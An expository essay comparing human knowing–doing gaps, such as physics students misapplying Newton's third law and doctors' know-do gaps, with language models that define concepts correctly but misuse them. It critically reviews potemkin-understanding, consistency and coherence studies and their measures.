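# Human knowing–doing gaps as a baseline for judging incoherence in language models

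## What is a knowing–doing gap, and why compare models with people?

A knowing–doing gap occurs when a person or program states or explains a principle correctly but fails to use it correctly. Education researchers have long studied such gaps in students, and health researchers have measured them in doctors. More recently, computer scientists have reported them in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

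A well-known example comes from physics. Newton's third law holds that when two objects interact, they exert equal and opposite forces on each other. The Harvard physicist Mazur (2007) wrote in *Confessions of a converted lecturer* that all students can recite this law after a couple of months of instruction. Yet when a teacher asks about a collision between a heavy truck and a light car, many students answer that the truck pushes harder. The forces are equal, but the car comes off worse because the same force gives a lighter object a larger acceleration. *Connecting Three Pivotal Concepts in K-12 Science State Standards* (2016) traces the mistake to a confusion of force with acceleration. In *Exploring Pedagogical Content Knowledge of Physics Instructors and Teaching Assistants*, Maries and Singh (2013) report that among about 900 students at the University of Pittsburgh, 73% chose the truck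 before their course and 39% still chose it afterwards.

Language models can produce something very similar. *ChatGPT as a tool for honing teachers' Socratic dialogue skills* (2024) reproduces an exchange with ChatGPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, about a car pushing a truck whose engine is off. After the user questioned the first answer, the model's reply repeated that Newton's third law still holds, but ended with the claim that the car might push the truck harder than the truck pushes back. The implications of this resemblance depend first on what counts as knowing and what counts as doing.

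### Stating, explaining, applying and acting

Those two words cover at least four things, and a person can do some of them without the others. A student states the third law when she recites it. She explains it when she can say why the car crumples even though the forces are equal. She applies it when she gets the truck question right. She acts on it when, for example, she designs a coupling between a truck and a trailer and allows for the force in both directions without anyone telling her that the law is relevant.

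*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes models that gave flawless instructions for comparing two decimal numbers (write one above the other, line up the decimal points) but could not reliably compare them. The reverse can also happen. In interviews reported in *U-Shaped development of Newtonian concepts* (2010), a student could not remember Newton's third law when asked for it, but correctly said that a toy car and a block exert the same force on each other.

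The gap between applying knowledge and acting on it is clearest in medicine, where researchers call it the know-do gap. *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China* compared how village and township doctors treated standardized patients (people trained to present the symptoms of an illness) with how the same doctors said they would handle a hypothetical case. Correct management meant ordering a chest X-ray or a sputum test, or referring the patient. The doctors managed 81% of the hypothetical cases correctly, 45 percentage points more than with the standardized patients. They could evidently apply what they knew to a described patient, so ignorance does not explain what they did in the clinic.

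Medical educators make similar distinctions. In 1990 the physician George Miller proposed a pyramid with four levels, "knows", "knows how", "shows" and "does"; the lower two test knowledge and the upper two test behaviour, as *A competency framework for librarians involved in systematic reviews* recounts. The pyramid has no separate level for explanation, and "shows", which means performance in a simulation, falls somewhere between applying a principle and acting on it.

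Models' actions now matter because developers build agents, systems in which a model chooses actions as well as writing answers. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), gpt-oss-20b had to navigate a simple grid. In three illustrative failures, it correctly reported that a direction was blocked but chose that direction anyway. These examples, from an experiment covering 3,194 steps, show that this can happen but not how often.

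### The conditional gap

To measure a gap, an experimenter needs a statement task, which asks for a definition, rule or explanation, and an application task, which a person or model can do only by using the principle on a case. The conditional gap is the share of application tasks failed among those whose matching statement task was passed:

conditional gap = P(application wrong | statement right)

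The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose 100 students each get one task of each type, with these invented results:

| | Application right | Application wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement right | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Statement wrong | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 53 | 47 | 100 |

The conditional gap is 32/80, or 40%. This excludes the 20 students who could not state the law, because a student who does not know the law has no gap between knowing and doing.

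Calculating the conditional gap requires paired answers, because the two averages alone don't determine it. Subtracting one average from the other gives 80% minus 53%, or 27 points. But with the same totals, anywhere from 27 to 47 students could have stated the law and misapplied it, so the conditional gap could be anywhere from 34% to 59%.

The Pittsburgh figure of 39% comes from the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice mechanics test that does not require students to state the law. It would be a conditional gap only if every student could have stated the law. Mazur remarks that all of them can, but this is a teacher's observation, and there are exceptions. Another student in the *U-Shaped development* interviews, asked to put the third law in his or her own words, blended the first law with the second.

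*PaperGuide* (2026) does the paired calculation for two small models. Each had to work out scores for three options and then pick the best one. The PaperGuide model reasoned correctly on 16.5% of steps, and on 8.3% of steps it both reasoned correctly and picked the right option. Its conditional gap, the share of correctly reasoned steps on which it failed to pick the right option, was therefore 49.7%. The gap for the comparison model, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, was 58.4%. Both gaps are calculated only from the minority of steps where the model reasoned correctly.

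The size of the measured gap also depends on how demanding the statement task is. If the task is easy, people who never knew the principle can pass it, and their failures to apply it then inflate the gap. In *Awareness Without Application*, 71.2% of nursing students recognised the value of community activities for health, but only 22.2% correctly identified a concrete example. Agreeing that something is valuable is much easier than defining it, however, and only 18.8% of the students could define the related term "health assets".

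### What a language model does with a question

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next token is (a token is often a word or part of a word). Developers train it on a very large body of human writing, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. They usually train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

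The prompt is the text that a user or experimenter supplies. To produce an answer, the program draws one token according to the computed probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Because the answer is a sample, the same prompt can yield a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. A single success or failure is therefore weak evidence, and an experimenter needs repeated runs to tell a real gap from an unlucky draw.

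Models also differ from students in what they carry over between questions. A student who has just recited the third law probably still has it in mind when answering the truck question. A model keeps no state from one call to the next, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, so the earlier statement can affect the later answer only if it is still in the prompt. The survey uses "knowing-doing gap" for cases where a model correctly describes how to solve a problem, or even gives the correct algorithm, but then executes it wrongly. Having a separate program run the algorithm avoids this problem.

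Many models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer, and developers train reasoning models to benefit from these steps. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) point out in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that a model that fails a problem can solve it by generating a longer chain. They compare this to a student who cannot solve a problem in her head but solves it at once with pen and paper. A knowing–doing gap that appears when an experimenter forces an immediate answer may shrink or vanish when the model can write out steps first.

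### Competence and performance

The pen-and-paper case relies on a distinction from linguistics. *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (Chomsky, 1965) separates competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of language in concrete situations. Limited memory, distraction and slips all affect performance. For example, a sentence with three clauses nested one inside another can follow every rule of English grammar, but a listener may fail to understand it because they can't hold enough of it in memory.

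Reciting a rule is itself a performance, so we can't equate knowing with competence and doing with performance. For Chomsky, reciting a rule isn't a particularly good guide to competence either, because every speaker has mastered a grammar but few could state it, and what speakers report about their own competence may be wrong. When a student recites Newton's third law but misjudges the collision, the teacher has seen two conflicting performances. The student may understand the law but have been misled for a moment by the picture of the heavy truck, or she may only have memorised a sentence. Mazur had a hint of the second possibility when a student asked him whether to answer according to what he had taught or according to the student's own way of thinking.

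Crediting a program with knowledge is contentious, so Millière and Rathkopf restate the distinction in terms of performance and competence. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can succeed without competence by cheating, or fail despite having it because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily discount models' successes but tend to take their failures at face value. The complaint seems reasonable, but anyone who blames a failure on the conditions should name the condition and show that removing it restores success, since otherwise no failure could count against competence.

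It is also unclear where in a model to look for competence. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests treating the probabilities a model assigns to strings of text as its competence, and its answers to prompts as its performance. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) instead used a simple classifier trained on the internal states of a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, as it processed medical cases. Given one hazardous and one benign case at random, the classifier would rank the hazardous one higher about 98% of the time, yet the model's written answers caught only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper describes this as a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does. However, the percentages measure different things, so subtracting them is not very meaningful. Also, a classifier's ability to extract information from a network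 does not show that the network uses that information to produce an answer.

### What a human baseline is for

A human baseline measures how people do on the same tasks as the models, and its most basic use is to show how large a gap is normal. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tested 15 models on 400 scenarios about human rights in everyday life, and all 15 scored lower on reasoning about what a situation permits than on comprehending the situation. The drop was 24% on average, 5% for GPT-6.1-sol, and between 28% and 37% for the four weakest models. These are differences between average scores, not conditional gaps. They are enough to rank the models, but judging whether 5% is small or 24% is large requires knowing how people would do on the same scenarios.

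There is probably no single human figure to compare models with. Doctors in China used X-rays or sputum tests 47 percentage points more often in hypothetical cases than with standardized patients, and in Delhi the difference was 62 points, according to *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients*. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues more generally that claims about "human-level" performance depend on the benchmark and on the people sampled. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions, response format and tools as the models. That seems sensible for general abilities, but for Newton's third law, people who have taken a physics course would be a more informative group.

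A human baseline can also test whether a gap disproves understanding, because some arguments against models rely on a premise about people. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) hold that a person who can clearly define a concept will be able to use it, and they call failures in models that break this pattern "potemkins". Researchers can check this premise. If many people define a concept correctly and then misuse it, a correct definition is not good proof of understanding in people or in models. That result would not show that models do understand, however. Mazur saw the gap in students and concluded that many of them did not understand the law. Anyone who agrees with him can conclude the same about a model with the same gap, and excusing the students but not the model would require a reason to treat them differently.

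Finally, human gaps suggest causes to look for. A tutorial reproduced in *Student Behavior and Epistemological Framing* (2007) gives the typical student reasoning about the truck: the car reacts more in the collision, so it must feel the bigger force. A teacher can address that specific confusion. For doctors, *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases* explains that comparing knowledge with practice helps separate poor knowledge from poor incentives, which call for different remedies. When a model makes a familiar human error, it may have learned the error from human writing. When it makes an error that people rarely make, such as explaining perfectly how to compare decimals and then comparing them wrongly, that is a reason to examine how the model computes. The human baseline alone cannot confirm either hypothesis.

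### Why "people do it too" settles little

Similar gaps in people, where they exist, do not show that a model understands, although they are often cited in reply to reports of gaps in models. People and models can fail equally often for different reasons. A student may misjudge the collision because she confuses force with acceleration, while a model may give the same answer because its training text contains many students' mistakes. The people in the comparison may not understand either. A difference from people also would not show that the model lacks understanding. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model that learned a general method of addition unlike the human one would still be competent at addition.

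The reply does not show that a model is reliable either. Reliability depends on how often errors occur in the work at hand and whether anyone catches them. The Chinese doctors' gap was human, and it still meant that most of the visits went wrong. Two systems with the same error rate can also differ in how easy they are to supervise. Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that existing safeguards developed around the mistakes people commonly make. For example, casinos rotate their dealers because long repetition leads to errors, and hospital staff write on limbs before surgery. In their view, people's mistakes tend to cluster in topics where they also admit ignorance, while language models' mistakes are spread more evenly and come without such warnings. They were describing the models of early 2025, and how far the contrast holds for later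 ones would need to be tested. If it does hold, a model could match the human conditional gap exactly and still need different checks, because a supervisor would not know which answers to look at.

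## What gaps between defining and using a concept have been found in models?

The best-known study of such gaps is by Mancoridis and colleagues, who call them potemkins after Potemkin villages, facades built to look like real settlements. In their opening example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, clearly and correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme. When the researchers asked it to write in that scheme, it produced words that did not rhyme, and when they asked whether the words rhymed, it said they did not. The researchers hold that no human would give this combination of answers.

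### Interpretations, keystones and potemkins

Mancoridis and colleagues treat a concept as a set of rules for sorting things, such as the rules that decide whether a poem is a haiku. They write X for the set of all strings of text that bear on the concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function that marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0):

f: X → {0, 1}

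Only one interpretation of a concept, f*, is correct. The set F_h contains every interpretation a human might have. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, rather than five, seven and five, has one of the wrong interpretations in F_h and will make the same mistake in every haiku she writes.

A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings that exposes every human misunderstanding. Formally, for any f in F_h:

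if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*

A teacher who has such a set needs to ask only about its members. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation matches f* on all of S but differs from f* elsewhere. Each string on which it differs is a potemkin. Exams written for people are therefore valid tests of models if models misunderstand concepts only in the ways that people do.

This reasoning depends on Mancoridis and colleagues' claim that people misunderstand a concept in only a few, structured ways, out of countless possible ones, so a handful of well-chosen questions will catch their misunderstandings. Most of the study uses only one question, which asks for a definition.

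Taken strictly, the premise implies that people who define a concept correctly never misuse it, so the human conditional gap should be zero. The framework doesn't allow for slips, because an interpretation gives each string one fixed answer. Real people are less consistent. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave 70 participants the same everyday reasoning problems twice, and their accuracy the first time correlated only moderately with their accuracy the second time (r = 0.60). A looser premise, that people who can define a concept rarely misuse it, is easier to believe, but "rarely" has to be quantified. Physics students who recite Newton's third law but misjudge the truck example are a reason to doubt that the rate of misuse is always low.

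### The benchmark

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques (such as haiku and slant rhyme), 9 ideas from game theory (such as Pareto optimality, where nobody can gain without someone else losing) and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). They asked seven models to define each concept and graded the 224 definitions themselves. The models got 94.2% right. The researchers then used three kinds of task to test how each model applied the concepts it had defined correctly.

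In the classification task, a model had to judge whether an example was an instance of the concept. Each concept from literary techniques and game theory had five true and five false examples, and economics PhD students supplied the game theory ones. The examples for the biases were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether the writer of a post showed a given bias, and the majority view counted as the right answer.

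In the generation task, a model had to produce a new instance of the concept that met extra constraints, such as an analogy about friendship that used dialogue and contained the word "gravity", or a game with exactly three Pareto optimal outcomes. In the editing task, the model had to change an existing example so that it did or did not fit the concept, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing section.

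The study's main measure, the potemkin rate, is the conditional gap with one adjustment. Someone who guesses on a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rates to make a rate of 1 correspond to guessing. They did not adjust the rates for generation and editing. The published overall rates are 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The table below gives the classification rates without the doubling, so every column shows the percentage of answers that were wrong.

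| Model | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 29 | 43 | 36 |
| Claude-3.5 | 25 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 38 | 35 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 27 | 41 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29 | 38 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24 | 39 | 52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| Overall | 28 | 40 | 40 |

On every task, every model misused concepts it had defined correctly. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the seven, made the fewest errors in classification but tied for the most in editing.

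### Do the scores measure misunderstanding?

The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that the doubling inflates the numbers and makes them harder to read. Doubling is justified only if the errors come from guessing. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its error rate will be (1 − k)/2, and doubling this gives 1 − k, the share of questions on which it was guessing. Doubling also leaves the published columns on different scales, so classification appears to be the hardest task when it had the lowest error rate. The post also wrongly halves the generation and editing rates, which makes the models look twice as good on those tasks as they were.

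The same post calls the Reddit data a joke. That seems too harsh, since people do have to recognise biases in ordinary writing, but the labels are more open to dispute than those in game theory, where a definition settles the answer. Some of the "errors" on biases may be disagreements about what a stranger was thinking. The error rates are consistent with this, as all seven models made more classification errors on biases than on game theory (41% and 9% for DeepSeek-R1).

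In game theory, each model produced only one generated example per concept, so its score depends on nine answers at most. Gemini-2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every one that counted, while Claude-3.5 failed two of nine. The extra constraints also make these failures hard to interpret. A model can construct a valid zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, but still break a rule about which numbers to use. The constraint for symmetric games even looks impossible to meet, because it requires all the numbers to be unique across both players, and in a symmetric game each payoff available to one player is also available to the other. This affects only one concept in nine, so it can't explain why two models failed every answer that counted.

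Game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 graded edits, so the overall editing error rate of 40% mostly reflects performance on small payoff tables. For literary techniques, the editing error rate was 25% for three of the models and 58% for DeepSeek-R1, but these figures are based on only about a dozen edits each.

The LessWrong post also questions the use of definitions as the keystone, since students can memorise them to pass exams and it is unclear how many people who can define a concept can also use it. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, accepting that one definition may not be enough. They ran a simulation in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly to pass the keystone. Longer keystones only modestly improved performance on ten further questions about the same concept.

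This helps, but less than it might seem to. Requiring a model to get all ten further questions right sets a very high standard. A model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, would get all ten right only about 35% of the time. The simulation also shows only that longer keystones work poorly for models, not that a definition works well for people.

### What about people?

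Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure a human conditional gap on their tasks. People took part as annotators, who wrote examples or judged answers. The researchers did consider whether people would fail the tasks too, and responded with selected model errors that they thought a person who understood the concept would not make. They picked these examples because they are striking, and the examples don't show how often people who can define the concepts would make other mistakes on the same questions.

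This is the most serious weakness of the study, because the word "potemkin" includes a claim about people. The results show that these seven models often misused concepts they could define, but whether the misuses were potemkins depends on the human error rate, which the study didn't measure. The LessWrong post also calls for a human baseline, and guesses that the human rate would be lower than 20–30%. That may well be right, but it is another guess, and its author was comparing it with the mistakenly halved figures.

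The annotators could easily have provided a partial baseline. Three psychologists judged each pairing of a Reddit post and a bias, with a definition of the bias on the screen. How often one of them disagreed with the other two would indicate how hard the question is for an expert who can see the definition. A better test would ask ordinary people to define the concepts first, as the models had to.

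### Models that disagree with themselves

A model might misuse a concept because it has a wrong but stable idea of it, like the person who writes 5-8-5 haikus, or because its answers about the concept conflict. To distinguish these cases, Mancoridis and colleagues ran a separate test of incoherence. They asked nine models to produce five true and five false instances of each concept. In a new query, they showed each model its own example and asked whether it was an instance of the concept. A model is incoherent when its answer conflicts with what it was asked to produce.

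This test needs no human grader because it compares the model only with itself. The average score, again doubled, was 0.22, so about 11% of the verdicts conflicted with the original example. The conflict rate was 32% for GPT-4o and 31% for Claude-3.5, but only 2% for the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Claude-3.5's verdicts on game theory were slightly worse than chance.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that incoherence, as well as wrong understanding, underlies the potemkins. Their figures support this much better for some models than for others. DeepSeek-R1 almost never contradicted itself, but it got about half of its edits wrong. Claude-3.5 often contradicted itself, yet it had the lowest error rates in generation and editing. The LessWrong post describes the same mismatch in reasoning models but offers no explanation. One possible explanation is that a model may make a mistake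 and then repeat it when checking its work, which would look coherent. That would be a stable misunderstanding, which is the kind people have according to the framework.

The study's other automated test starts from questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. When a model answered a question correctly, the researchers had it write five related questions, answer them, and grade its answers. To stop a model from scoring well by approving everything, they also had it insert subtle errors into answers and grade those versions. In one example, a model was asked how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but then did not grade that answer as correct.

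The overall rate was 0.62, or 31% of gradings before doubling. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on the rate of potemkins. They argue that when a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the rejection must be wrong, which shows a misunderstanding, and that when it approves a wrong answer, the test misses one. This is reasonable, but it applies to the 31%, since the doubled figure is no longer a share of anything. The test also counts every conflict as a misunderstanding, when some could be chance errors that repeated sampling would reveal. Finally, if a model fails to introduce an error when asked and then correctly approves the answer, the test counts a failure to write a convincing mistake as a failure to understand the concept.

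### Generator–validator consistency

Researchers were checking models against their own answers before 2025. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) reports that ChatGPT correctly answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. The paper calls the first kind of question a generator query and the second a validator query. A model is consistent on a pair of queries if its validator answer agrees with its generator answer.

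If a consistency test only asked a model whether its own answer was right, a model that always said yes would get a perfect score. Li and colleagues avoided this in two ways. For some tasks, they requested both correct and incorrect answers and picked at random which to show the validator. For others, they turned the validator query into a choice between two options and shuffled the order. With either method, a model that ignored the content of the answer would be consistent only half the time.

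Of the four models tested, GPT-3.5 was consistent 79.1% of the time on average, the older OpenAI model text-davinci-003 77.0%, GPT-4 75.8% and the open model Alpaca-30B 59.9%. Consistency varied widely between tasks. GPT-4 was consistent 95.3% of the time on factual questions and 75.6% on ordinary arithmetic, but only 62.0% on a puzzle that required changing one number in a sum to reach a new total. On a task that required sticking to an assigned persona when given a conflicting request, it scored 52.0%, which is close to chance. This suggests that a single consistency score for a model doesn't mean very much.

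Li and colleagues also found that further training removed much of the inconsistency. They collected Alpaca-30B's responses, kept only the pairs in which generator and validator agreed, and trained the model on those. Its consistency rose from 60% to 93%, and both its answers and its judgments became more accurate, even though the training data didn't label which answers were correct. High consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, however, because a model can give a wrong answer and then judge it correct.

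The later *RankAlign* (2025) measures the gap more finely, by comparing how strongly a model favours each of many candidate answers when generating and when validating. For one small model, Gemma-2-2B, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.764 on questions such as whether a poodle is a mammal. Generation and validation can therefore broadly agree and still produce opposite answers on borderline cases, which a yes-or-no count would record as contradictions.

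### The generative AI paradox

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) made a stronger claim, and it did so with a partial human baseline. People generally need to understand something before they can produce expert work. The paper's hypothesis is that models don't, because their training rewards them for reproducing expert-like text whether or not they understand it. Write g for performance at generating answers to a task t, and u for performance at understanding them. The hypothesis is that

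if g(human, t) = g(model, t), then u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

where ε is some reasonably large number. In words, a person who writes as well as the model should understand noticeably better than the model does.

The paper tested this in two ways. In the first, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote answers to problems from 13 language datasets, including dialogue, summaries and common sense, and then tried to choose the right answer to such problems from a list. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at choosing them. Both models did so on 7. On a summarisation dataset, GPT-4's accuracy at choosing fell from 100% when the wrong options were obviously off topic to 19% when they were subtly wrong, while people's accuracy fell much less.

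This is evidence about people, but it compares the averages of two different groups, so it can't give a conditional gap. Crowd workers did the choosing, while the score for human writing came from reference answers that other people had written for the datasets.

In the second test, the models wrote passages and then answered multiple-choice questions about them. GPT-4, for example, wrote a story in which three friends spent years "sketching designs" for a house, and then answered that they had sketched only one design. The crowd workers answered questions about the models' passages more accurately than the models did. *The Generative AI Paradox* never tested people on passages they had written themselves, but assumed they would be nearly perfect. This assumption is plausible for short stories, but like the potemkin premise, it sets a human standard without testing people.

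*Explain-Query-Test* (Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro, 2025) turned the second test into a general procedure. A model writes an explanation of a topic, writes questions and answers based on it, and then has to answer the questions. The resulting scores correlated moderately with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. So models that do well on ordinary exams also tend to do better when tested on their own explanations, though a moderate correlation allows for many exceptions.

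In the potemkin results, the seven models got 40% of the generation tasks and 28% of the classifications wrong overall, which doesn't fit neatly with the paradox. If generating is easier for models than judging, they should make fewer errors in generation. The two error rates aren't directly comparable, because random guessing would get half of the classifications right and almost none of the generation tasks. Still, the results suggest that the direction of the gap depends on the tasks.

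### What later models do

GPT-4 and the models in the potemkin benchmark are now old. Newer tests mostly use different tasks, so we can't infer a current model's potemkin rate from them, but they show whether similar gaps persist.

*KLEAR* (2026), a Korean-language benchmark, keeps the knowledge a question requires the same while increasing the work needed to apply it over three levels. Faulty application accounted for 37.3% of three Korean models' errors at the lowest level and 76.9% at the highest. The researchers also gave eight models the relevant knowledge in the prompt. At the middle level, this raised accuracy to at least 83.3% for all but one model. At the highest level, accuracy was still only 62.7% to 94.3%, and it rose by a further 2.9 to 15.3 points when the prompt also explained how the knowledge applied.

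Supplying the knowledge avoids the argument over keystones, because nobody then has to decide whether a correct definition proves understanding. On this evidence, the gap persists in 2026, but its size varies greatly between models, and the best of them made few errors even at the highest level.

Other models show much larger gaps. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini on problems about competing sellers who choose where to locate. Over 135 judgments, GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy about a quarter of the time but carried one out only once. GPT-5-mini did better, and in one of the five conditions its rates of correct description and correct action were both 25.9%, which the paper says closed the gap completely.

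There was probably still a gap between describing and acting in that condition, even though the two averages matched. The paper's table lists a gap of 14.8%, which makes sense if the figure counts cases where the description was right and the action was wrong. With 27 judgments per condition, that would be four failures among seven correct descriptions, a conditional gap of 57%. The averages matched because the model also acted correctly in four cases that it had described incorrectly. Across all five conditions, the same calculation gives GPT-5-mini a conditional gap of 78%, based on 36 correct descriptions. These are small models tested on a narrow set of problems, and they seldom described a correct strategy.

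Stronger models may have subtler gaps. *InvestPhilBench* (2026), which tests whether models can follow the methods of well-known investors such as Warren Buffett, found that weaker models did much worse at applying a method than at describing it. In the strongest models, the gap appeared only as a difference between two of the benchmark's scores. The paper attributes the gap to training on text, which it says can teach models to describe a procedure but not to use it reliably. *Comprehension Without Competence* goes further and attributes the gap to the architecture of language models, which treats descriptions of an algorithm and worked examples of it as text to be continued, so learning one need not help with the other. Neither explanation easily accounts for differences as large as those in *KLEAR* between models that all learned from text.

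The evidence on incoherence is also mixed. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asked models the same question many times and had a judge sort the answers into incompatible positions. Frontier models, the most capable ones available, scored well, while models with narrow extra training often contradicted themselves. But answering a repeated question consistently is easier than giving consistent answers to different questions. The paper also warns that some of the incoherence reported in frontier models may reflect ambiguous questions or indifference between the options. This caution also applies to the potemkin study, particularly for concepts with unclear boundaries, such as slant rhyme.

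*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven recent models obey the law of total probability. Under this law, the chance of an event must equal the average of its chances in each possible situation, weighted by how likely the situations are. When a problem supplied all the numbers, every model came close to obeying the law, so the models could evidently do the calculation. When the models had to supply the probabilities themselves, four of the seven gave estimates that conflicted with the law however the researchers worded the question, although the conflict was small for the GPT model. Averaging over repeated answers would not remove these conflicts.

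Step-by-step reasoning seems to make models more coherent. In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), the smallest version of GPT-5.4 had consistently ordered preferences 58.2% of the time with reasoning on, compared with 41.3% for the standard version with reasoning off. This agrees with the low incoherence of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 in the potemkin study. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses "incoherence" to mean errors that vary from one attempt to the next, so its finding that models become more incoherent the longer they reason doesn't necessarily contradict these results. A model could reason its way to a different wrong answer on each attempt and still stand by each answer when asked to check it.

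## Why do students who can state Newton's laws still misjudge motion?

Mancoridis and colleagues assumed that people who can define a concept will use it correctly, but they did not test this. Physics education researchers have collected relevant evidence since about 1980, much of it on Newton's three laws. Under the first law, an object keeps moving in a straight line at constant speed unless a net force acts on it. Under the second, net force equals mass times acceleration. The third is the law of equal and opposite forces from the truck example.

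### The coin and the curved tube

In 1982, John Clement published a question about a coin tossed straight up. Students had to draw an arrow for each force on the coin when it was halfway to the top of its flight. The hand stops pushing when it lets go, so the only force, ignoring air resistance, is gravity, which points down and slows the coin. Many students also drew an upward arrow, which they called the "force of the throw" in interviews. *Impetus-Force-Like Drawings May Be Less Common Than You Think* (Robertson, Goodhew and Heron, 2022) gives Clement's figure as 75% and notes that his students had already studied forces. Clement concluded that they thought continuing motion needs a continuing force, whereas under Newton's first law only a change in motion needs a force.

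McCloskey, Caramazza and Green reported a related mistake in 1980. They showed students a drawing of a ball passing through a curved tube and asked them to draw its path after it came out. The right answer is a straight line, because nothing pushes the ball sideways once it is out. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics*, a news report on the study, 33% of the students drew a curved path for a C-shaped tube, and 51% did so for a spiral. In interviews, some said that the tube would give the ball a curving "momentum" that would eventually run out. This resembles the medieval theory of impetus, in which an internal push keeps an object moving and gradually fades.

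Robertson and colleagues report that 32 of the 47 participants in the tube study had taken a high-school or college physics course. If 51% of the 47 got the spiral wrong, that is 24 people, and only 15 participants had not taken one. So at least nine people who had taken a course must have drawn the curved path.

The size of the error also depends on how the experimenter presents the problem. In *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985) asked people to pick out the natural path of a ball leaving a curved tube, from either a moving display or still pictures. Adults did better with the moving display. Someone who draws the wrong path may still recognise the right one when she sees it moving, so her drawing may not show everything she knows about motion.

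The early figures may also be too high for today's students. Robertson and colleagues gave slightly modified versions of the old questions to students at six American universities after they had covered the topic. Impetus-like drawings were less common than in the original studies on both the coin question (644 students) and the tube question (214 students), and their frequency varied between classes. A third question concerned the forces on a swinging pendulum. In the original study, 63.0% of students drew a horizontal force in the direction of motion, although nothing exerted it. Only 14.5% of the 429 new students drew a horizontal force in either direction, and the figure ranged from 4.5% to 36.8% across groups.

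Robertson and colleagues can't tell why their results are so different. Fewer students may now start out with the impetus idea, or teaching may have improved, since all the courses in their sample drew on physics education research. They also warn that their sample probably overrepresents students from wealthy backgrounds. Whatever the reason for the difference, data from 1982 are not a suitable human baseline for a current language model.

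### A test built from wrong answers

*The initial knowledge state of college physics students* (Halloun and Hestenes, 1985) describes a test meant to be easy for teachers to grade and to identify what students believed. Over three years, more than 1,000 college students took versions of it. The early versions required written answers, and Halloun and Hestenes used the most common misconceptions in those answers as the wrong options in a multiple-choice version. A student who held one of these misconceptions would usually find an option that matched it.

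They then checked whether the questions worked as intended. Eleven graduate students agreed on the right answer to every question. In interviews, introductory students almost always repeated their written answers and were hard to talk out of them. This suggests that most of the wrong answers reflected settled beliefs rather than slips.

Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer (1992), in *Force Concept Inventory*, kept about half of these questions and added others. The original version of the Force Concept Inventory (FCI) had 29 questions, and its wrong options covered 28 distinct misconceptions. One type of question concerns a car that is pushing a heavier truck. The student has to compare the force that each vehicle exerts on the other. In paraphrase, the options and the beliefs behind them are:

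| Answer | Belief it suggests |
|---|---|
| The two forces are equal | Newton's third law |
| The truck pushes harder | Greater mass means greater force |
| The car pushes harder | The more active object exerts the greater force |
| Only the car pushes | Only active agents exert forces |
| Neither pushes, and the truck is just in the way | Obstacles exert no force |

Hestenes and colleagues trace the second and third answers to students' metaphor of an interaction as a struggle, in which the stronger side exerts more force. They call this idea the dominance principle and list it among the last misconceptions that students overcome.

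The metaphor suggests how someone can recite the third law and still get the question wrong. People use "force", "energy" and "power" more or less interchangeably in everyday speech. A student can learn a sentence about equal and opposite forces without connecting it to the struggle she imagines when a truck hits a car. Halloun and Hestenes warn that students whose misconceptions go uncorrected will learn to express them in scientific vocabulary, and so appear to have learned some physics.

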